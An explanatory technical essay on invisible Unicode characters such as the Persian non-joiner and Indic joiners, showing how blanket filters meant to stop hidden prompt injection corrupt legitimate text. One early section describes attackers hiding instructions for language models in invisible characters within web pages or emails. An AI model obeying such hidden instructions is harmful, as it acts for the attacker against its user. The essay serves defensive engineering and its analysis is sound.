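# Legitimate uses of joiners, bidi marks and variation selectors that blanket stripping breaks

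## Invisible characters and the filters that delete them

The Unicode standard assigns a number to every character that computers exchange as text, including a few hundred that are invisible. These invisible characters control how the visible characters around them connect, the order in which a line runs, or which of several shapes a symbol takes. Persian, Arabic and Hebrew text, the Indic scripts, Chinese, Japanese and many emoji all use them. Attackers also use them to write instructions that a language model receives but people can't see, so some developers delete invisible characters from any text before a model reads it. This removes the hidden instructions, but it also changes legitimate text, sometimes giving a character a slightly wrong shape and sometimes changing a whole word.

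### Stored text and drawn text

A computer stores text as a sequence of numbers. Unicode calls each number a code point, and technical documents write it as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits, so capital A is U+0041 and the Arabic letter noon is U+0646. Unicode has room for 1,114,112 code points. Version 18.0, released in September 2026, brings the number of characters to 172,808, according to the Unicode Consortium's release announcement.

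Stored text consists of code points, and rendering software chooses their shapes, or glyphs, from a font each time it draws the text. The choice depends on context, as the Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, a chapter of the standard, explains with Arabic. An Arabic letter can have one shape when it stands alone and others at the beginning, middle and end of a connected group, but its code point is the same in all four places. Two stored letters can also become a single glyph, as "f" and "i" do in many fonts. Display order can differ from stored order too. Software stores Hebrew roughly in the order a person types it and draws it from right to left, but it draws an English phrase within the sentence from left to right.

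Software therefore uses neighbouring characters to decide how to draw text. The letters alone usually give the right result, but a Persian writer may need to keep apart two letters that the Arabic script would normally connect, or a full stop after an English name in a Hebrew sentence may appear on the wrong side of the name. A word processor could record the correction as formatting, but plain text is only a sequence of code points. The Unicode Consortium's principle is that plain text must hold "enough information to permit the text to be rendered legibly, and nothing more". Invisible characters supply that information when the letters alone do not.

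Attackers exploit the fact that two strings can look identical on screen but differ in storage, because one contains an invisible character that has no effect where it stands. An invisible character can also change how letters connect, so that two strings with the same visible letters look different, and ordinary writers depend on this.

### Three families and one property

The invisible characters that change how text looks fall into three families.

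| Family | Main code points | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Joiners | non-joiner (ZWNJ, U+200C), joiner (ZWJ, U+200D) | The non-joiner keeps neighbouring characters from connecting or fusing; the joiner makes them connect or fuse |
| Directional characters | marks U+200E, U+200F and U+061C; paired controls U+202A to U+202E and U+2066 to U+2069 | Settle the order of text that mixes left-to-right and right-to-left writing |
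| Variation selectors | U+FE00 to U+FE0F and U+E0100 to U+E01EF, and four more for Mongolian | Pick a registered shape for the character before them |

According to the Unicode Consortium's *Special Areas and Format Characters*, two neighbouring characters can fuse into one glyph, connect by a stroke, or stand unconnected. A joiner is a hint to use the most connected form the font offers, and a non-joiner is a hint to use the least connected. Rendering software should take these hints into account but may disregard them.

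Directional characters are either marks or paired controls. A mark works alone, like an invisible letter with a fixed direction. Paired controls set the direction of a stretch of text, with one character opening the stretch and another closing it. Cutting, pasting or deleting text can remove one half of a pair and leave the other, so the Unicode Consortium tells programmers whose software modifies text to keep the pairs matched. A broken pair affects text only up to the end of the paragraph.

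Variation selectors are the most tightly regulated of the three. A selector changes the look of the character before it only if the Unicode Consortium has listed that exact combination.

A few other invisible characters affect only where words and lines may break, not the shapes of letters. The most common, the zero width space (U+200B), marks word boundaries in languages such as Thai and Khmer, which put no visible space between words. A filter that deletes a whole range of code points removes these characters too, and the text loses the places where a line could break.

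Nearly all these characters share a property called Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, whose name is easily misunderstood. The property determines what software should draw when it does not support a character. A program with no font for the Devanagari letter ka should draw a box so that the reader knows something is there, but a program that does not support the joiner should draw nothing, because the joiner has no shape of its own. According to the Unicode Consortium's implementation guidelines, the property covers almost all format characters, all variation selectors and a few others, such as the fillers of the Korean script. It also covers unassigned code points that the Consortium has reserved for future characters of this kind.

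"Ignorable" thus describes a fallback for software that does not support the character. According to the same guidelines, software that supports joiners or variation selectors does not ignore them for display, since their purpose is to change the display. The guidelines also include the example of a joiner between two ordinary letters x, which does nothing because it has nothing to connect and no ligature to form. Whether an invisible character matters depends on its neighbours as well as its code point, so a fixed list of code points cannot determine it.

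### Why attackers use them

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that a model reads for a user, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Invisible characters can hide these instructions because a person checking the content sees only the ordinary text, while the model also receives the invisible characters.

The Unicode Consortium has begun to address this problem itself. *Make sequences with multiple variation selectors in a row formally non-conformant* (Freytag, Davis and Scherer, March 2026) proposes defining a default-ignorable character as "misplaced" when it appears where it has no reasonable interpretation, such as a variation selector straight after a carriage return. The proposal warns that misplaced characters can hide information from users and be used in injection attacks. The Unicode 18.0 announcement reports clearer conformance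 rules for variation selectors and a recommendation that software make non-conformant uses visible, citing attacks on AI applications as the reason.

Their remedy is to display the misplaced character as the box used for a missing glyph and leave it in the text. Reviewers can then see it, and legitimate writers are unaffected as long as "misplaced" is defined correctly. This does little for an automated pipeline where no person sees the text before it reaches the model, and developers of those pipelines delete the characters instead.

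### Blanket stripping

Blanket stripping means deleting every character on a fixed list wherever it stands. One line of Python is enough:

```python
clean = re.sub(r"[\u061c\u200b-\u200f\u202a-\u202e\u2060-\u2069\ufe00-\ufe0f\U000e0100-\U000e01ef]", "", text)
```

The square brackets hold ranges of code points, and the function replaces each match with an empty string, regardless of the characters on either side. This illustrative filter removes both joiners, all the directional characters and the variation selectors other than the Mongolian ones. It also removes the zero width space and some invisible mathematical operators that fall in the same ranges.

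The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) contains a Persian example that shows what the filter does to a word.

| | Stored code points | Letters | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0646 0627 0645 0647 200C 0627 06CC | noon, alef, meem, heh, non-joiner, alef, yeh | "a letter" (the kind one posts) |
| After | 0646 0627 0645 0647 0627 06CC | noon, alef, meem, heh, alef, yeh | "names" |

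In the original, the non-joiner stops heh from connecting to the alef after it, so heh takes its word-final shape and the ending that follows begins separately. Once the filter has deleted U+200C, the rendering software finds heh next to alef and connects them, as Arabic script normally requires. The word still has the same six visible letters in the same order, but it now means "names". A reader can often guess from the rest of the sentence that the writer meant "a letter", but the difference is gone from the stored text, and nothing there marks where a character was deleted.

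A defender of the filter can cite the Unicode Consortium, which says that spell-checkers and search functions should normally filter out the joiners when they look for matches. The Consortium also writes in its implementation guidelines that the two characters "are not intended to represent semantic differences between strings". If a search engine may ignore them, it is fair to ask why a model's input filter may not.

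Part of the answer is that the statement is only a generalisation. The Persian pair is an exception, and the chapter that recommends filtering for search includes a warning about "blind filtering" in scripts where joiners can be part of the spelling, most notably the Indic ones.

A search function compares simplified copies of two strings and then shows the user the original, whereas a stripping filter replaces the original with the simplified copy. The Unicode Consortium's *Conformance*, the chapter that defines what software must do to comply with the standard, makes the same distinction. A program that purports to leave the interpretation of a text unmodified may only swap sequences that the standard defines as equivalent. The chapter expressly states that deleting characters the program does not interpret counts as a modification. Deletion is still allowed, but a developer cannot accurately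 describe it as harmless clean-up.

Keeping the original for the user and sending only the stripped copy to the model reduces the harm but does not remove it. The model may well infer the intended word when asked for a summary, but when asked for a translation, a correction or an exact quotation, it can carry the damage into its output.

### Identifiers and running text

Much of the official advice on invisible characters concerns identifiers, where deletion is far easier to defend. An identifier, such as a domain name, username or variable name, is a string that names one thing. Its main security requirement is that people can tell it apart from other identifiers. Fraudsters can exploit two domain names that look alike but lead to different sites, and an invisible character is an easy way to make such a pair.

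The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Identifiers and Syntax* (2025) advises designers of general-purpose identifiers to remove joiners, variation selectors and the other default-ignorable characters unless a particular domain needs them. One reason is that these characters are meant to change how text is displayed but don't always do so. Two usernames that differ by a non-joiner might look distinct on one phone and identical on another. A system can also display each name as its owner typed it but ignore the invisible characters when comparing names. The Persian "a letter" and "names" would then count as the same username, and only one person could have it.

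The Unicode Consortium acknowledges that a blanket exclusion of joiners makes it impossible to create identifiers that look right for common words in some languages. The harm is limited, though, because an identifier only has to name something. Someone who cannot register a word in its proper spelling can choose another word or accept a slightly wrong spelling.

People can avoid a troublesome word when they choose an identifier, but not in prose or messages that are already written, where changing the spelling changes the content. The Unicode Consortium explicitly notes that excluding characters from identifiers does not affect their general use in documents. A developer who applies a list of characters barred from identifiers to emails or web pages is using it for a purpose its makers excluded.

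When a registration system refuses a name, the applicant finds out at once and can try again. But if a filter deletes a non-joiner from an email on its way to a model, neither the sender nor the recipient is told, and the first sign of trouble may be that the model answers a question about a letter as if it were about names.

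## The non-joiner in Persian

Persian uses the Arabic alphabet with a few extra letters. Most of the letters connect to their neighbours, in print as well as in handwriting. When Persian spelling requires two letters inside a word to stay apart, the writer types a non-joiner between them. According to the Unicode Consortium, the name for this character in the Iranian national character standard is "pseudo space".

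### How letters connect

A typical Arabic letter has four shapes, called isolated, initial, medial and final. Rendering software chooses among them using a Unicode property called the joining type, which records the sides on which a letter can connect. The script runs from right to left, so the right-hand letter of a pair comes first. The Unicode Consortium's chapter on Arabic defines the joining types, and GNU's documentation for its Unicode library lists the shapes for each.

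| Joining type | Connects to | Shapes | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-joining | The letter before and the letter after | Isolated, initial, medial, final | beh, noon, meem, heh, yeh |
| Right-joining | Only the letter before | Isolated, final | alef, dal, reh, zain, waw |
| Left-joining | Only the letter after | Isolated, initial | None in Arabic; a few letters in the Manichaean and Phags-pa scripts |
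| Transparent | Nothing; the software skips it | Not applicable | Vowel marks above or below a letter |

Spaces, digits and most punctuation are non-joining, which means that nothing connects to them.

To draw a letter, the software checks whether the letter connects to the characters before and after it, skipping any transparent marks. Two characters connect if the earlier one can connect forwards and the later one can connect backwards. A letter connected on both sides takes its medial shape, and a letter with no connection takes its isolated shape. A letter connected only to the character before it takes its final shape, and one connected only to the character after it takes its initial shape.

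The non-joiner does not change this procedure. It is itself a non-joining character, so the letters on either side cannot connect to it. It therefore has an effect only where the two letters would otherwise have connected, and does nothing after alef or reh, which never connect forwards. The context rules for domain names express this condition as a formal pattern.

Joining types are only an approximate guide to what a reader sees. In a 2008 discussion of domain names, Alireza Saleh pointed out that a non-joiner after the letters tah and zah is usually invisible, although both are dual-joining. Whistler (2008) replied in *ZWNJ and CONTEXT* that tah can fuse with a following meem or yeh into a single glyph, which a non-joiner would prevent.

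### Two word pairs

The Persian words for "names" and "a letter" illustrate the procedure. The non-joiner in "a letter" is between heh and the second alef.

| Letter | Joining type | Shape in "names" | Shape in "a letter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| noon | Dual | Initial | Initial |
| alef | Right | Final | Final |
| meem | Dual | Initial | Initial |
| heh | Dual | Medial | Final |
| alef | Right | Final | Isolated |
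| yeh | Dual | Isolated | Isolated |

Only two letter shapes differ, but they change where the stem ends. "Names" is *nām* ("name") with a plural ending that begins with heh. "A letter" is *nāme* with an ending that means "a", and the heh belongs to the stem, where it stands for the final vowel. Readers can tell from the final shape of heh that the stem has ended.

The problem is worse than in the standard's example, because many writers also put a non-joiner in "names", between meem and heh, to set off the plural ending. Their spellings of the two words differ only in where the non-joiner goes, so deleting it makes them identical.

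The second pair comes from the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Source Code Handling* (2024), which advises designers of programming languages and editors. The Persian word for "update" is spelled beh, heh, non-joiner, reh, waw, zain. Without the non-joiner, it becomes Behrooz, a man's name. Heh then connects to reh, which changes heh from its final to its medial shape and reh from its isolated to its final shape. The last two letters look the same in both words because neither reh nor waw connects to the letter after it.

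The same document also shows a non-joiner typed by accident between waw and zain in this word. It doesn't change how the word looks, but a compiler that compares code points treats the two spellings as different names and reports a confusing error. The Consortium recommends that programming tools accept the non-joiner after heh and warn about the one after waw.

### Where Persian uses it

The non-joiner, marked here by a hyphen, is used most regularly after the verb prefix *mi-*, as in *mi-khāham*, "I want". It also comes before the plural ending *-hā*, as in *khāne-hā*, "houses", and inside many compounds, such as *ketāb-forush*, "bookseller". *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration* (2025), a study of converting between Persian and Tajik spelling, also lists the object marker and a few other endings.

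Many words need no non-joiner before a suffix because their last letter never connects to the next one. *Kār*, "work", ends in reh, which is such a letter, so the plural ending is already separate.

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2025), in *H-Net++*, counted uses of the non-joiner in a Persian training corpus of about 1.6 billion tokens (words and pieces of words). Compounds accounted for 45.2% of non-joiners, verb forms for 28.7%, plurals for 15.3% and other affixes for 7.8%. The share for compounds may be inaccurate, since their example is *dāneshgāh*, "university", which Persian writers normally spell without a non-joiner.

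Deleting the non-joiner connects the letters of *mikhāham*, but the word is still recognisable because no other word has those letters. *Khānehā* becomes harder to read. The heh that ends the stem connects to the heh of the plural ending, so two medial hehs appear in a row where the first should have its final form. The Unicode Consortium counts the plural ending and some proper names among the cases that require a non-joiner, and warns that removing it will result in "text with a different meaning, or in meaningless text".

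### Other languages

Dari, the Afghan variety of Persian, also uses the non-joiner. Ottoman Turkish, which also used Arabic script, needs it to show certain vowels correctly. Standard Arabic does not need it. Whistler advised domain registries to reject Arabic-language names that contain one and to accept names in which Persian words use it.

A developer who tests a filter on Arabic text may therefore see no damage and conclude that the filter is safe for the Arabic script. But Persian is about as common on the web as Arabic. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that 0.70% of pages in the July 2026 crawl by Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, were mainly in Persian and 0.65% mainly in Arabic.

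The non-joiner has a smaller role in German. Good typesetting software fuses letter pairs such as "fl" into one glyph, but German typographers avoid this where the two letters belong to different parts of a compound. *Auflage* ("edition") consists of *auf* and *lage*, so a non-joiner goes between the "f" and "l" to prevent the fused glyph. UnicodeFYI's *Zero Width Non-Joiner (ZWNJ)* describes the same use for "fi" and "ff". Deleting the non-joiner makes the typography slightly worse but doesn't change the word or its meaning.

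### Deleting, replacing or keeping it

A developer who does not want invisible characters in Persian text can delete the non-joiner or replace it with an ordinary space. A space also prevents joining, so the letters keep the shapes the writer intended.

| | Kept | Deleted | Replaced by a space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes | Correct | Letters connect | Correct, with a wide gap |
| Words counted in *mi-khāham* | One | One | Two |
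| Line break after *mi* | No | No | Possible |
| Distinction lost | None | "A letter" and "names" | Adjective "bought" and verb "bought" |

The word counts follow from a Unicode Consortium rule that software ignores joiners and non-joiners when it looks for word and line boundaries. Tajik, a close relative of Persian written in Cyrillic, supports treating these forms as single words. According to *Connecting the Persian-speaking World through Transliteration*, forms written with a non-joiner in Persian are generally written as one word in Tajik.

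*Joint Persian Word Segmentation Correction and Zero-Width Non-Joiner Recognition Using BERT* (Doostmohammadi, Nassajian and Rahimi, 2020) gives the example of "bought". With a non-joiner, *kharidāri-shode* is an adjective, as in "the bought goods". With a space, the same letters form a verb phrase. Replacing the non-joiner with a space thus avoids the confusion between "a letter" and "names" but introduces one between the adjective and the verb phrase.

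Keeping the non-joiner causes no trouble for search if the software ignores it when comparing strings, as the Unicode Consortium recommends. Software that compares code points exactly can fail without warning. *Structural Stress and Learned Helplessness in Afghanistan* (2026), which analyses a collection of Dari narratives, describes such a failure with two versions of the letter kaf. Arabic and Persian keyboards produce different code points for kaf, though the letters look identical, and a similar pair exists for yeh. The researchers' keyword search missed every match in six categories, including the closure of schools to students, which appeared in 442 narratives. A keyword list with non-joiners would fail in the same way on text from which a filter had deleted them.

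The non-joiner appeared in 38% of the Dari responses, and the researchers recommend replacing it with a space before tokenisation, which splits text into the units a program processes. They warn that tokenisers not built for the character split words in the wrong places. The replacement suits a program that counts words, because it separates *mi* from the verb stem and lets the program recognise the same stem in other forms. It suits a translator or proofreader less well, because it introduces spelling errors.

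Language models use a tokeniser with a fixed vocabulary of word pieces learned from a large body of text, so a change in spelling can change the pieces that the model receives. Mortazavi and colleagues give the example of the verb "I go", which people type in several ways. A tokeniser may treat each spelling as a different item unless a developer first converts them to one form. Deleting every non-joiner would make the spellings with and without one identical, but it would also merge words that differ only in that character. The spelling with a space would still be different.

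### Measurements on Persian text

Doostmohammadi and colleagues tested whether a model can restore missing non-joiners. They collected 500 sentences from Twitter, news sites and discussion forums, chose many of them for their difficulty, and corrected the spacing by hand. Then they trained BERT, a language model, to predict whether a space, a non-joiner or nothing should follow each letter. In one version, they removed all spaces and non-joiners from the text. In another, they trained the model on sentences with artificial spacing errors and then gave it the text as typed.

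They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of non-joiners in the text that belong there with the share of required non-joiners that are present. A perfect text scores 1.

| Source of the non-joiners | 500 difficult sentences | Test part of an edited corpus |
|---|---|---|
| The writers themselves | 0.57 | Not applicable |
| BERT, from text without spaces or non-joiners | 0.80 | 0.93 |
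| BERT, from text with spacing errors | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Parsivar, a Persian text-cleaning tool | 0.24 | Not tested |

BERT placed non-joiners more accurately than the people who wrote the difficult sentences, even though its input had no spaces. Much of the information can therefore be recovered from the letters and the context. A filter that deletes only non-joiners would leave an easier problem, because the spaces would remain, and current models are far stronger than BERT. Still, BERT did not reach a perfect score even on the edited corpus, so deleting non-joiners and then restoring them would add errors to text that was correct at the start. Parsivar made the difficult sentences worse, which is a reason to be wary of cleaning up Persian with a ready-made tool.

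Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama tested how damaged text affects language models. Their model, H-Net++, reads text as bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, so it needs no fixed vocabulary. Its accuracy stayed above 50% when they corrupted 40% of non-joiners, whereas models with fixed vocabularies failed badly when more than 20% were corrupted. In their summary of robustness, H-Net++ scored 69.4%, an older byte-based model 61.2% and a Persian version of GPT-2 45.3%. These results fit the explanation that unfamiliar spellings break words into pieces on which the model had little training.

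These results are weak evidence about deletion, however. The paper does not specify whether "corruption" means deleting non-joiners, moving them or adding new ones. Its abstract attributes the summary scores to damaged non-joiners, while its results section attributes them to spelling noise in general. All the models are also tiny by current standards, with at most a few hundred million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). H-Net++'s score on a set of language tasks fell by only 0.7 points, from 76.6 to 75.9, when the researchers removed its special treatment of the non-joiner but left the character in the text.

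Naziri and Zeinali (2024), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Misspelling Correction with BERT and Levenshtein Distance*, compared two versions of ParsBERT, a Persian relative of BERT. Version 3.0 can produce words with non-joiners and version 2.0 cannot. When the researchers deleted non-joiners from both the correct answers and the models' suggestions, version 3.0 scored the same as before. Version 2.0 improved by at least 3 to 4% on every measure for misspellings that happen to form another real word. Version 2.0 improved because it was no longer penalized for omitting a character it could not write. The study does not show that deleting non-joiners from the input helps, because the models read the same text in both cases. Naziri and Zeinali still recommend version 3.0 for practical use.

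No published experiment appears to have compared a current large language model's answers on the same Persian documents with non-joiners kept, deleted and replaced by spaces, so the size of the effect on such a model is unknown. A useful test would include word pairs such as "a letter" and "names" in sentences where the context does not show which word is meant, because accuracy averaged over ordinary text could hide mistakes on those words.

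### Writers who leave it out

The best argument for deletion is that Persian writers often omit the non-joiner themselves. The Academy of Persian Language and Literature, the official authority on spelling, publishes rules for its use, but Doostmohammadi and colleagues observe that few people follow them even in formal writing. Some writers type a space instead, some type nothing, and some add a non-joiner where a space belongs. This is partly because of keyboards. Many phones put the non-joiner key next to the space bar, which makes slips easy. The standard Persian layout in Windows requires Ctrl+Shift+2, according to a report in LibreOffice's bug tracker.

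Persian readers therefore see all these spellings every day, and the training data of a model trained on web pages includes them too. Such a model can probably interpret *mikhāham* correctly with or without the non-joiner, and deleting it probably does little harm to a rough summary of a chat message.

The argument is weaker for carefully spelled text. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report a non-joiner share of 3.2% for Twitter, 9.8% and 12.3% for two news collections and 15.6% for academic writing. They do not define what the percentage counts, but the differences are large, so a filter changes a newspaper article or a research paper much more than a tweet with few non-joiners.

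Writers also omit the non-joiner selectively, whereas a filter deletes every one. Someone who types a space instead in "a letter" still keeps heh and alef apart, so the word does not turn into "names". A writer who types neither can see on the screen that the word has changed and correct it. The writer cannot do this when a filter deletes the character after the text is sent and before it reaches the model.

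People who find the non-joiner a nuisance do not always want it simply deleted. behzadian (2020), in *Do not use ZWNJ and ZWJ in post name (slug and url)*, asked the developers of WordPress, the website software, to keep non-joiners out of web addresses because they make the addresses ugly. behzadian also notes that the Persian word for "text messages" is wrong without the non-joiner before its plural ending.

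Proofreading is the hardest case for the tolerance argument. Naziri and Zeinali describe the connected spelling of such plurals as incorrect in formal writing. Suppose a user pastes a correctly spelled application letter into an assistant and asks for a list of spelling mistakes. If the assistant's input filter deletes non-joiners, the assistant can report a mistake in every plural that the filter damaged, and the user will find none of them in the original.

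## Joiners in Indic scripts

Most major Indian scripts, and the Sinhala script of Sri Lanka, descend from Brahmi and build syllables in much the same way. Hindi, Marathi and Nepali use Devanagari, while Bengali, Tamil and Malayalam have their own scripts. In Indic scripts, the joiner and non-joiner control whether neighbouring consonants fuse into one shape. Persian spelling needs only the non-joiner, but Indic text uses both.

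### Consonants, vowels and the virama

A consonant letter in an Indic script has a built-in vowel, usually a short "a", so the Devanagari letter ka (U+0915) spells "ka", not "k". To write "ki" or "ku", a writer adds a vowel sign, which replaces the built-in vowel. To write "k" alone, the writer adds a virama (U+094D in Devanagari), which cancels the vowel. Hindi speakers call this sign *halant*, Bengali speakers *hasant*, Malayalam speakers *candrakkala* and Tamil speakers *puḷḷi*.

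The virama also builds consonant clusters. The syllable "kṣa" is stored as ka, virama and ssa, but rendering software normally fuses the two consonants into a conjunct and draws no virama. The Unicode Consortium's chapter on South Asian scripts illustrates how much conjuncts vary. In "kṣa" the original letters are no longer recognisable, in "kka" one letter sits above the other, and in "gdha" the first letter loses its vertical stem and joins the next. A good font may contain hundreds of conjuncts, but they have no code points of their own.

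### Three ways to draw a cluster

A writer who does not want the default conjunct can put an invisible character straight after the virama.

| Stored code points | Invisible character | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0915 094D 0937 | None | The conjunct "kṣa" |
| 0915 094D 200D 0937 | Joiner | A reduced ka, called a half-form, next to a full ssa |
| 0915 094D 200C 0937 | Non-joiner | A full ka with a visible virama, next to a full ssa |

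All three strings spell the same sounds. The options of a visible virama and a half-form both come from ISCII, the Indian national standard on which Unicode based its Indic code points. According to the Unicode Consortium's *Indic Scripts and Languages*, ISCII encodes a visible virama as two viramas in a row, and a half-form as a virama followed by a nukta, the dot that turns one letter into another. Unicode replaces the second virama with the non-joiner and the nukta with the joiner.

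If a font lacks a conjunct, the Unicode Consortium tells software to use half-forms, or to show the virama if the font lacks those too. Hindi readers may therefore see the same cluster drawn differently from font to font, even in text without joiners.

A filter that deletes both characters reduces all three strings to the plain one. In Hindi the difference is usually stylistic, and the Unicode Consortium's *Proposal on Clarification and Consolidation of the Function of ZERO WIDTH JOINER* describes the choice between conjunct and half-form in Devanagari as typographic variation. The change can still be conspicuous in a syllable with short "i", whose Devanagari sign stands to the left of its consonant cluster. In "tri" the sign comes before the whole conjunct, but with a non-joiner after the virama, the software draws ta with its virama, then the vowel sign, then ra. Deleting the non-joiner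 moves the vowel sign from the middle of the syllable to the beginning.

In a language textbook, an author can show the half-form of ka by itself by typing ka, virama and a zero-width joiner with nothing after them. If the joiner is stripped, the page shows an ordinary ka with a visible virama, which no longer matches the explanation next to it.

### Where deletion damages a word

The Malayalam word for "eyewitness", *dṛksākṣi*, contains ka followed by virama twice, but the writer wants a conjunct in only one of those places. The Unicode Consortium gives the word's code points.

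| Code points | Characters | Syllable |
|---|---|---|
| 0D26 0D43 | da, vowel sign for vocalic r | dṛ |
| 0D15 0D4D 200C | ka, virama, non-joiner | k, with a visible virama |
| 0D38 0D3E | sa, vowel sign aa | sā |
| 0D15 0D4D 0D37 0D3F | ka, virama, ssa, vowel sign i | kṣi, with a conjunct |

The word is a compound of *dṛk*, "sight", and *sākṣi*, "witness", with the non-joiner between them. Without it, the software fuses the *k* of *dṛk* with the first *s* of *sākṣi*, and the Unicode Consortium calls the resulting spelling incorrect.

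Sinhala has the opposite default. Software normally leaves the virama visible, so writers have to type a joiner to fuse two consonants, as in the Sinhala spelling of Sri Lanka.

| Code points | Characters | Syllable |
|---|---|---|
| 0DC1 0DCA 200D 0DBB 0DD3 | sha, virama, joiner, ra, vowel sign ii | śrī |
| 0020 | Space | |
| 0DBD 0D82 | la, anusvara (a nasal sign) | laṁ |
| 0D9A 0DCF | ka, vowel sign aa | kā |

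In the Sinhala spelling of "Sri Lanka", the joiner reduces ra to a stroke attached to sha. If it is stripped, sha carries a visible virama and a full-sized ra follows. The Unicode Consortium calls this version "unacceptable", but says the name stays legible if the space between the two words is deleted. Sinhala also uses the reduced ra, and a similar reduced ya, in many ordinary words.

In Bengali, the joiner settles an ambiguity. Bengali writers spell the vowel of the English word "bat" with a reduced ya, called *ya-phalaa*, followed by the vowel sign aa. The borrowed word "rash" therefore begins with ra, hasant and ya. But ra before another consonant normally shrinks to a small mark above it, called *repha*, so the software has to choose which of the two letters to reduce. By default it reduces ra. The Unicode Consortium specifies a joiner immediately after ra to reduce ya instead:

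```
with joiner:     09B0 200D 09CD 09AF 09BE 09B6   "rash"
without joiner:  09B0      09CD 09AF 09BE 09B6   repha above a full ya
```

Only the reduced ya distinguishes "rash" from *rāś*, "a whole lot". Deleting the joiner produces a spelling of neither word. The joiner here comes before the virama, whereas in Sri Lanka it comes after, so a filter that spares joiners only after a virama would still damage "rash".

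The Devanagari letter ra has a similar choice of shapes. Marathi uses both the repha and the *eyelash ra*, which can be stored in two ways. One is a separate letter, rra (U+0931), followed by a virama. The other is the ordinary ra (U+0930) followed by a virama and a joiner, a sequence the Unicode Consortium keeps for compatibility with version 2.0 of the standard. Deleting the joiner turns the eyelash into a repha, but text stored with rra is unaffected, so two Marathi documents that looked identical can look different after the same filter.

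Stripping joiners does more damage in Braj Bhasha, a language of northern India that also uses Devanagari. According to the same chapter, the language makes a grammatical distinction between a repha above ya and a full ra followed by a reduced ya. As in Bengali, a joiner before the virama selects the full ra, so a filter that deletes the joiner merges the two forms.

### Where deletion changes only the style

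Many other joiners in Indic text select between two shapes that readers accept as the same spelling. The Unicode Consortium describes these examples.

| Script | What the joiner or non-joiner selects |
|---|---|
| Bengali | Whether a consonant fuses with its vowel sign, as in "gu" and "hu" |
| Malayalam | Traditional conjuncts or the simpler shapes of the reformed spelling |
| Gurmukhi, used for Punjabi | A reduced first consonant, as in older texts |
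| Telugu | Whether ra at the start of a cluster takes the reduced shape of older texts |
| Odia | Whether the two parts of the sacred syllable *om* fuse |

According to the chapter, the two Bengali shapes have the same meaning and the font usually determines which one appears, but some users still want plain text to record the writer's choice. Deleting the joiners in these cases does no harm to a summary or translation, but a scholar who asks a model to transcribe an old Punjabi text exactly would lose detail.

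Other joiners have no effect. The Unicode Consortium permits a Bengali keyboard to insert a joiner before the hasant in every ya-phalaa, so that one key always produces the same sequence, although only a ya-phalaa after ra needs it. *L3Cube-MahaPOS* (2026) kept the joiners in its Marathi sentences that changed the appearance of a character and removed the redundant ones.

*A Word-Level Digital Reader of the Prasthanatrayi with Sankara's Bhasya* (2026), which describes software for reading Sanskrit philosophical texts, makes a good case for deleting joiners. The digitised sources contained joiners and non-joiners that earlier typists had inserted to force a particular rendering, as in *sāṅkhya*. These characters interfered with dictionary lookup. The developers deleted them with a single program applied to both the dictionary entries and the displayed text, so the two matched. The program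 has the advantage of handling only one language and a known set of books, which a filter for arbitrary text lacks.

### The Tamil exception

Tamil uses the same system of built-in vowels, but its consonants rarely fuse. The Unicode Consortium explains that software normally draws a Tamil consonant cluster as separate letters with a visible puḷḷi, a dot above the consonant that has lost its vowel. A non-joiner between most pairs of consonants would therefore not change what the reader sees.

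In Tamil, a joining character has an effect only where a conjunct exists. The same chapter lists two conjuncts, kssa and shrii, and ICANN (2024), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, also counts two in its rules for Tamil names. However, the Unicode Consortium's security standard says that Tamil uses a joining character in only one specific case, which it does not identify. This is most likely kssa, stored as 0B95 0BCD 0BB7. A non-joiner after the puḷḷi (0BCD) keeps ka and ssa apart.

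If a filter deletes that non-joiner, the reader may see the traditional conjunct where the writer wanted two separate letters. Both forms are acceptable, and the separate letters are now common even without a non-joiner, so blanket stripping does little harm to modern Tamil. *grapheme-kit* (2026), a software library for Tamil and Sinhala, deletes both joiners when it standardises Tamil text. Its Sinhala rules instead correct the order and composition of vowel signs and viramas. Testing a filter only on Tamil would miss the damage it does to Sinhala, just as testing only on Arabic would miss the damage to Persian.

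### Older Malayalam text

Malayalam has *chillu* letters for some consonants without a vowel. They occur only inside or at the end of words. The common ones had no code points of their own until Unicode 5.1 in 2008, so writers stored them as a consonant, a virama and a joiner. The Unicode Consortium lists the old and new forms.

| Chillu letter | Older text | Since version 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| nn | 0D23 0D4D 200D | 0D7A |
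| n | 0D28 0D4D 200D | 0D7B |
| rr | 0D30 0D4D 200D | 0D7C |
| l | 0D32 0D4D 200D | 0D7D |
| ll | 0D33 0D4D 200D | 0D7E |

In the older text, the joiner is part of how a letter is spelled, so deleting it leaves only a consonant with a virama. At the end of a word, the virama becomes visible, and Malayalam readers can take it for a short neutral vowel. For example, *avan*, "he", ends in the chillu letter n. Replacing that letter with an ordinary na and a visible virama gives *avanŭ*, "to him".

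Inside a word, stripping the joiner may fuse the consonant with its neighbour. The chapter gives the modern spelling of the English loanword "enroll", in which chillu n stands beside the letter rra. Older text would store that pair as 0D28 0D4D 200D 0D31. Without the joiner, this becomes 0D28 0D4D 0D31, which software should draw as a stacked conjunct that readers always pronounce "nt", so "enroll" reads roughly as "entoll".

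A developer can avoid most of this damage by converting the older sequences to the new code points before deleting any joiners. *Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System for Indic to Indic Languages* (2023) includes both steps when preparing text for translation. It removes joiners from Hindi, Bengali, Malayalam and several other languages on the grounds that they add nothing to the meaning, and it converts old chillu encodings to new ones. The conversion has to come first because the old chillu sequences can't be recognised once their joiners are gone.

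Even then, the sequence na, virama, joiner, rra is ambiguous, because some older writers used it for the side-by-side letters and others for the stacked conjunct. The Unicode Consortium advises treating it as the conjunct only when the text is known not to use it for the side-by-side form. A general-purpose filter seldom has that information, but it can leave the joiner in place so that a reader or a later program can still decide.

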